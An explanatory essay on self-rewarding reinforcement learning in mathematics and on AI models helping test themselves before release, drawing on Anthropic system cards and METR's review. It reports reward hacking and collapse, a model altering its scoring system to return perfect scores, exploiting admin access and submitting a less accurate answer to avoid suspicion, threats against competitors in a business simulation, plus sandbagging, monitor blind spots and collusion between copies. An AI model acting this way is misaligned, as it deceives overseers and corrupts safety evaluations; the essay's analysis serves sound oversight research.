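In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and gets a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known right one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Known right answers are hard to get, especially for problems that experts struggle with, so some researchers take the reward from the model itself. The model may grade its own attempts, or it may answer each question many times and get a reward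 for every attempt that agrees with the most common answer.

### Voting for the wrong answer

Suppose a model answers question A correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. If it answers nine times, the wrong answer wins the vote about 73% of the time, and training makes the model give that answer more often. Once the model gives it 75% of the time, it wins 95% of these votes. On question B, the same model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. The table assumes that the most common answer always wins and that each round of training doubles its odds.

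| Rounds of training | Right answers to question A | Right answers to question B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |

The rewards are identical for the two questions because the vote depends only on how often the answers agree. Average accuracy still rises if most questions are like B. If 70% are, it rises from 54% toward 70%, even though the model's most common answer hasn't changed on any question. A user could get nearly the same accuracy without training by taking a large vote on each question.

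*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) both prove that, for a single question, this kind of training drives the model towards always giving the answer it already preferred. The second proof assumes that the winning answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of votes. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, it turned two wrong answers right and one right answer wrong.

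### The generation-verification gap

Self-training can improve a model more if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this advantage the *generation-verification gap*. In its simplest form, the gap is the accuracy of the answers the model approves minus the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model produces 100 answers, 50 of them right, and approves 45 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 approved answers, 75% are right, a gap of 25 points over the full set of answers. Training the model to imitate the approved answers could bring its accuracy close to 75%.

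Now suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong answers come from a false belief that also affects the model's judgment. The model approves all 30, as well as 6 of the other 20 wrong answers. Only 56% of the approved answers are right, and the gap shrinks to about 6 points. The false belief caused 30% of all the answers but 37% of the approved ones. If the model learns to reproduce this mixture and keeps judging in the same way, its accuracy soon peaks and then falls.

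| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong because of the false belief | Wrong for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 37.0% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 41.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 49.6% | 50.4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.0% |

At first the model improves because it rejects most of its other errors. Once those are nearly gone, it still rejects a tenth of its right answers but never rejects an answer based on the false belief, so answers based on that belief slowly replace the right ones.

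Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2024 and earlier. It fell to about zero within a few rounds of self-improvement, and the models' answers became less varied. The smallest models had no gap to begin with. Most models also failed to improve themselves on information retrieval, perhaps because recognising the right fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Learning to agree

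In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using majority votes among its own answers. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. With each of three collections of training problems, its accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the collections, this peak matched the one reached by training with known right answers.

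The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of the accuracy that training with known answers eventually achieved. It then collapsed, just as the model's reward jumped. The model was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case in which a model reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer because that answer won agreement.

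The model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, whether or not its answers are right. It can therefore earn the highest possible reward by giving every question the same answer, at which point the overlap in errors, *c*, is 1.

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could avoid the collapse by stopping training early enough. They decided when to stop by measuring the model's accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, using the known answers. This requires far fewer known answers than ordinary training, but they still provide a check that is independent of the model. Training also stayed stable when all the votes were taken from the original model beforehand, because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing the votes. However, this method preserves any mistakes in the original votes.

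### Why many problems make it worse

Collapse happens with more than one model and more than one way of voting. He et al. tested five self-generated rewards, and nearly all their settings eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable only for a model already specialised in mathematics, and even that model collapsed when it was rewarded for its own confidence.

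The size of the training set strongly affects whether training collapses. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. In one experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems for which its initial vote was nearly always wrong. The model grew more confident in its wrong answers, yet it improved on other tests.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of training-set size as a race between settling on individual answers and developing a general preference. Each problem pushes the model towards its own most common answer, and in a large training set each problem gets a small share of the updates. But some parameters affect every answer in the same way, such as by favouring one number, and all the problems push on those at once. With few problems, the model settles on an answer to each before a general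 preference can grow, but with many it settles more slowly and the preference has time to take over.

In Ding's simplified mathematical model, doubling the strength of this shared influence cuts the number of problems needed for collapse to roughly a quarter. Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, and found that removing the shared influence prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked the training runs by risk better than it predicted whether a particular run would collapse.

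### When wrong votes cancel out

Shared parameters can also help, so question A is a limited guide to training on many questions together. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a training step adds up the changes from a whole batch of questions. They calculate that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own votes account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If wrong votes change the model in unrelated directions, those changes mostly cancel out, while the changes from right votes add up.

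In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still made right answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them. Of 66 hard problems outside the training set on which the model's vote had been wrong, the vote was right on 13 after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would produce.

Wilson and colleagues then put errors into the rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. Reversing about 31% by that rule made it slightly negative. A model can thus learn from many wrong votes if the mistakes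 have unrelated causes, but a misconception that affects many questions should still do harm.

Even in this favourable setting, training on votes improved the model less than training on known right answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, 20 steps of training on votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training on right answers raised it to 84.5%. The runs were short and used only one model. The errors from successive steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they might add up over a longer run.

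### When checking is easier

Counting votes uses little of a model's ability to judge. He and colleagues therefore also had models check their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. About 200 steps into training, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to over 80%.

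He and colleagues class this as an external reward, alongside rewards from compilers and proof checkers, because checking is much easier than solving. But the verdicts still came from the model, so they could be wrong in ways that an ordinary program doing the same arithmetic would not be. The dip at step 200 shows that training can push the model toward such mistakes.

### A verifier and a check on its complaints

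No simple program can check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained both to write such proofs and to judge them. It is the strongest evidence so far that self-verification can work on a hard task.

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then trained a *verifier*, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. The closer its score was to the experts', the higher its reward.

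The verifier could still earn full reward for giving a flawed proof a 0 even if the faults it listed were imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's reports as well, and used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which decides whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a report with invented faults no longer earned full reward. The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate. Those grades also came from the meta-verifier, so they are weaker evidence than new expert grades would be.

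The verifier's scores then became the reward for a *generator*, the model that writes the proofs. Before special training, the generator tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues made it write an assessment of its own proof and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76s + 0.24q(1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and q is the quality of the self-assessment, as judged by meta-verification. The table shows the rewards when q is 1.

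| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator earns some reward for admitting a failure and none for falsely claiming success. But s is the verifier's judgment, which can be wrong. If the verifier passes a flawed proof, the generator earns 0.76 for calling the proof flawed and up to 1.00 for calling it correct. The generator therefore learns to apply the verifier's standards and to overlook the same errors.

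### Competition results and their graders

For the competition problems, a single model wrote and checked the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then graded the best proof of each problem.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
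|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 points |

The two olympiad scores are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. The paper doesn't name the graders or state whether they were independent of DeepSeek. For another benchmark, it calls the graders "our experts".

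Even so, experts gave these grades, not the model. All 20 proofs that the experts accepted in full had passed all 64 checks. On the remaining problems, the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that it had learned to recognise many of its failures, but four unsolved problems are too few to estimate how often it passes a wrong proof.

A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring. Unlike the other two models, DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to get high scores from verifiers of this kind, which could explain part of its lead.

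### How far expert judgment stretches

Shao and colleagues used expert judgment to score the first proofs, to grade the verifier's reports and to grade the final competition proofs. Training went through several rounds. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and scoring each new batch by hand took longer. They first gave the experts several of the verifier's reports on each proof to speed up the work, and then automated it:

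1. The verifier writes several independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that finds a fault, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive these votes, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. Shao and colleagues discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

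In the last two rounds, this process replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but they give no figures.

The process relies on a generation-verification gap, since confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. However, the meta-verifier examines only the faults that the verifier reports, so it guards against false alarms but not missed faults. If each report independently has a 10% chance of catching a fault, all 64 reports will miss it only about once in 850 times. But if the verifier cannot detect the fault, the proof gets a 1 no matter how many reports the verifier writes, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

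DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore looks more like a model extrapolating from an early independent check than a model certifying itself. Its verdicts beyond the range of that check may well be right, but only a further independent check can confirm them. Expert grading of the competition proofs provided one, and the results support the extrapolation on those 24 problems.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports a later verifier that also learned from expert judgments through a meta-verifier. It accepts a proof only if all eight separate checks accept it. On new proofs, its F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed faults, was 82.1 out of 100. That was well ahead of GPT-5.5, but still far too low for the verifier's approval to settle whether a proof is correct. Developers could estimate how often automatic labelling lets a bad proof through by having experts grade a random sample of the proofs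 it labelled 1 in the final rounds.

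## A model helping to test itself before release

A false pass in training affects the model's later answers, while one in the tests before release can affect whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards. These tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. They need a lot of software to set up tasks, run the model, score its answers and add up the results. Engineers increasingly use AI models to write and repair that software.

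Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which presents the model and its test results, reports that staff used the model "extensively", through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software for its own tests, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a *misaligned* model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence how they measure it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

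The one-paragraph disclosure doesn't identify the tests that Opus 4.6 worked on, give the number of changes or name anyone who reviewed them. It is evidence that the model had an opportunity to affect its own scores, but not that it did.

### From an edited script to a wrong score

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 tasks that need some dangerous skill, and will add safeguards if the model solves at least 65. The test software runs out of memory and crashes on the 20 longest tasks. The model has solved 60 of the other 80, and it would solve 8 of the 20 if they ran to the end. An engineer asks the model to repair the test software so that the run can finish overnight.

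| Repair | Score | Safeguards added? |
|---|---|---|
| Provide more memory and run the 20 tasks again | 68 of 100 (68%) | Yes |
| Count each crash as a failure | 60 of 100 (60%) | No |
| Leave the 20 tasks out | 60 of 80 (75%) | Yes |

Counting crashes as failures takes a couple of lines of code and does what the engineer asked. Another program averages the results, and 60% goes into a report. The people deciding on safeguards see an ordinary number below the threshold. They could discover that it is a false pass only if someone looked at the individual tasks and noticed that half of the 40 failures were crashes.

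This could easily be an honest mistake, because counting a crash as a failure is often a sensible rule. But a model that wanted to avoid the safeguards could make the same edit, with the same reasonable comment above it, and a reviewer could not tell the two cases apart by reading the code.

Deliberate tampering might show up as a pattern over many edits. Unrelated mistakes in ten test scripts would probably raise some scores and lower others, whereas a model trying to look harmless would lower them all. It would also choose changes that attract little attention, such as a slightly shorter time limit. But an honest model with a fixed habit could produce the same pattern. If it counted crashes as failures in all ten scripts, every score affected by crashes would be too low.

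A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. On one AI research task, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Anthropic also ran an OpenAI model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of command-line tasks, where it scored 57.5% with one scaffold and 64.7% with another.

An engineer can check a repaired script without trusting the model that repaired it. The engineer can run the old and new versions on the same saved answers and examine every task whose score changes, or feed the new version made-up results with a known total, including a few crashes. A script that gives the same score every time is much easier to check this way than an LLM judge. However, these checks take time, which Anthropic's staff were short of.

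Anthropic has corrected several of Opus 4.6's published scores because its software for detecting cheating had missed some cases. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, an improved detector flagged three more solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version where several agents worked together, the detector flagged 11 solutions. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked, and the agents still solved 8 of the 11.

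These corrections are tiny, and Anthropic does not report that Opus 4.6 worked on the detector. The corrections still show that errors in evaluation software can go uncorrected until after publication. Both BrowseComp errors had raised the model's score, and so had a similar error on another test, Humanity's Last Exam.

There is also some evidence of deliberate tampering by a later, more capable model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes searching 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the transcripts, and a researcher read the 20 transcripts or excerpts that it flagged. In two of them, Mythos Preview had altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score.

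In another case, Mythos Preview had to predict some data. It used administrator access in an unexpected way to find the right answers, then used them to build several unfairly accurate solutions. It submitted one of the less accurate ones, reasoning that a nearly perfect result might look suspicious. Anthropic found this concerning but did not consider it a central example of sandbagging, because the model seemed to be hiding its cheating rather than its ability.

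Mythos Preview did this to get a good score while taking tests. It was not repairing tests or trying to appear weak. Still, a model can corrupt a measurement without a long-term plan against its developer if it is trying to get a high score and has access to the scoring system. The search may also have missed cases, because the researcher read only what Sonnet 4.6 had flagged. Like the meta-verifier in the last section, this review guards against false alarms but not missed faults.

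### Two reasons for accepting the risk

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6's work on its own evaluations posed no significant risk. First, models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Second, it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

Both reasons concern deliberate interference, so they offer no protection against honest mistakes. A well-meaning model could still have chosen the second repair in the table.

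The second reason is also partly circular. If Opus 4.6 had interfered with the tests for misaligned goals, the interference might have caused them to find nothing. But Anthropic had other evidence, including studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use by staff and selected customers, and tests by outside groups. An edit to a script at Anthropic would not change the results of an outside group using its own software. How circular the argument is therefore depends on which scripts Opus 4.6 edited.

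METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines both reasons in more detail. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a February version and a revised March version of a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report makes four general claims, and the first two are almost the same as its reasons for accepting the model's help.

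| Anthropic's claim | METR in February | METR in March |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agrees | Agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing monitoring | Agrees | Agrees |

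METR's agreement with the second claim is less reassuring than it sounds. METR was uncertain whether a model with bad goals would have left evidence of them, which makes finding none much less meaningful.

Finding nothing is less reassuring when the assessment is more likely to miss a problem. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there is a 5% chance before the assessment that the model has dangerous goals, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it would detect dangerous goals nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it would detect them only three times in ten, the chance is still about 3.6%.

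METR had two main reasons for doubt. A model may recognise that a test scenario is artificial and behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.6 had also misbehaved in ways that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, suggesting there might be more to find. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warns that the comparison is rough because it used different software and different methods for detecting cheating for each model. None of this misbehaviour shows that Opus 4.6 has a coherent dangerous goal, but an assessment that misses such behaviour may also miss more serious problems.

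The first reason, about training methods, relies partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make a dramatic change in its goals unlikely. METR replied that the two models might differ too much in scale and training for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance. In its February review, METR had also objected that Anthropic considered mainly goals a model might acquire in reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could produce misaligned goals too. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report.

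An earlier model's good behaviour may also be weak evidence of what a more capable successor might try. *Claude Mythos The System Card*, a critique of the later model's card, points out that Opus 4.6 may have attempted nothing serious because it knew it would fail.

### Claude as investigator and judge

Besides repairing test software, Claude models run tests and score the results. Anthropic used them in several testing roles for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026.

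| Model under test | Task | Models doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Probe its behaviour and score it | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself |
| Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Score it alongside other companies' models | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Mythos Preview | Look for sandbagging | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | Summarise its training transcripts for review | Opus 4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Probe its behaviour | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
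| Opus 4.8 | Review a draft of its alignment assessment | Mythos Preview |

The largest of these tests is the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic starts with about 1,150 short descriptions of situations, such as an opportunity to help a user commit fraud. An investigator model acts out each situation, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen measures.

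Anthropic had previously used an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model scoring its own work too leniently. But Mythos Preview was much better at drawing out worrying behaviour, so using only a weaker investigator would have made the audit less sensitive. Anthropic therefore ran every situation twice, once with a version of Opus 4.6 with fewer safeguards as the investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview investigating and judging itself.

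This was a reasonable way to deal with two kinds of error. A more capable investigator lowers *m*, the ordinary misses, while a separate model may lower *c*, the overlap in errors. Anthropic found that the choice of investigator changed some details but not the overall comparison between models. There was no measure on which Mythos Preview looked significantly worse than an earlier model in one set and significantly better than that model in the other.

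That result rules out only a large bias. If Opus 4.6 had rated the two models equal and Mythos Preview had rated itself well ahead, that would not have counted as a reversal. The published charts average the two sets, so readers can't see smaller differences between them. Anthropic also changed the investigator and the judge together, so if Mythos Preview had been a tougher investigator but a more lenient judge, the two effects could have cancelled out.

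Anthropic included other companies' models among the judges in a smaller audit with Petri, its open-source testing tool. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 conducted 362 investigations of each model. Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then scored every transcript on six measures, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the safety measures. This audit is better evidence against favouritism by Claude judges than the main audit, but it covered fewer situations and tested a significantly earlier version of the model.

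Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also relies mostly on tests Anthropic ran itself. Opus 4.7 helped with much of the alignment assessment, summarising training transcripts, investigating the new model's behaviour and scoring how well it followed the principles Anthropic had written for it. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 come from the same company and much the same training process. If both treat some kind of misleading answer as harmless, Opus 4.7 will approve it, and Mythos Preview may well approve it too. Their agreement would then be evidence of a shared standard within the Claude family, not of good behaviour. The comparison of more than 350 LLMs found that models from one company tend to make the same mistakes.

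The reviewer role is less vulnerable to this problem, at least when the reviewer raises an objection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 card and access to internal discussions about it. Mythos Preview judged the assessment mostly accurate but objected that no test looked for *training-gaming*, in which a model does what its training rewards for reasons of its own. Anyone can check that objection by reading the list of tests, without trusting Mythos Preview, but its judgement that the assessment was mostly accurate is much harder to check.

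Copies of a model might also cover for one another on purpose. Anthropic ran some small tests in which Opus 4.6 monitored another copy of itself in situations where a misaligned model might deliberately overlook bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. But an older model, Opus 4.5, did most of the grading, and METR expects that models can recognise staged situations like these. METR also notes that a message that makes one copy misbehave might work on the copy monitoring it.

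METR recommends using several different LLMs for important reviews and having people verify their judgements. Its example is Anthropic's use of an LLM for another task, scanning training exercises for any that reward seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of the exercises, and Anthropic had people do a basic check of those. People would also have to read some of the exercises the LLM passed to find out what it misses.

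### What the self-preference test measures

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models favour work that they believe is Claude's. Each model read transcripts of an AI agent at work and scored how safely the agent had behaved. Some transcripts included an unacceptable action, such as the agent giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic told the model either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's leading model had, and compared the scores.

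All the transcripts really came from a small Claude model that was not among the judges, so the judges could not recognise their own work and any difference in scores had to come from the label.

| Judge | Effect of the "Claude" label |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable favouritism, stronger when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test |
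| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points out of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview does not judge a transcript more leniently just because it is labelled as Claude's, but it does not rule out self-preference, which can occur without any label. In the behavioural audit, Mythos Preview judged transcripts of its own behaviour and might have recognised the style, a possibility the test deliberately excluded.

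The test also doesn't detect shared errors. If a judge doesn't treat an agent giving itself extra permissions as a problem, it will score the agent highly under either label. To find such errors, Anthropic would have to compare the judge's scores with an independent standard. The synthetic transcripts could provide one if people decided beforehand which actions were unacceptable.

The test also does not measure self-attribution bias, because it changes only the label and not where the transcript appears in the conversation. That bias is more likely to matter when a model repairs test software. Asking Claude Code to fix a script and then asking in the same session whether the fix is correct makes this bias more likely, so it is better to request the review in a new session.

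### What outsiders can add

An outside group can run tests that the developer did not think of. Andon Labs, for example, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending-machine business against other Claude models. The model turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Andon found it substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6.

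Anthropic found improvements on nearly all the measures in its own audit of the final model. It acknowledged that it had done little testing of long-running competition between agents and called Andon's assessment a valuable source of evidence. It was unable to give Andon the final model, which it expected to behave somewhat better than the version Andon tested. Andon's result revealed a gap in the audit, but it can't establish how the final model would behave.

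METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 risk report were different, because METR mainly examined Anthropic's argument. It saw an unredacted copy of the report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of the review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own measurements of Claude models and some published research by others.

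METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Part of its confidence came from the model's public use, which by March had gone on for weeks without a major incident. This evidence came from outside the assessment and does not depend on Anthropic's test scripts, but a few weeks of use is weak evidence about rare or slow-acting harms.

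Besides doubting the alignment assessment, METR mainly objected that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The model had reached roughly the level at which Anthropic's benchmark tasks could no longer rule out the next risk category. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

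At first, three of the 16 answered that this was likely with better supporting software, and two thought it already possible. All five changed their answers when Anthropic followed up with them, which made the result unanimous. METR suspects that the follow-up may have pressured them, and employees are an independent check on a model only if they are free to disagree with their employer. METR recommends tests that could set a firmer limit on the model's abilities.

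SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with this test had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at it than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in the other experiments.

METR depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence and for permission to publish. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training, and METR says the rewording did not affect any major conclusion. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

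Some of METR's recommendations would apply to a model that repairs its own tests. Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its staff's use of Claude Code, and METR advises raising this to nearly 100%. It also recommends attacking Anthropic's review processes, including code review, to see what gets through. Engineers could do this by hiding a few harmful edits among real repairs to evaluation scripts and counting how many the reviewers catch.

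METR does not list the evaluation code, or Opus 4.6's changes to it, among the material it received. Its agreement therefore supports Anthropic's overall judgement of the risk but is not evidence that the repaired scripts gave correct scores. To check the scores, an outside group could score the model's saved answers with its own software and compare the totals with Anthropic's.
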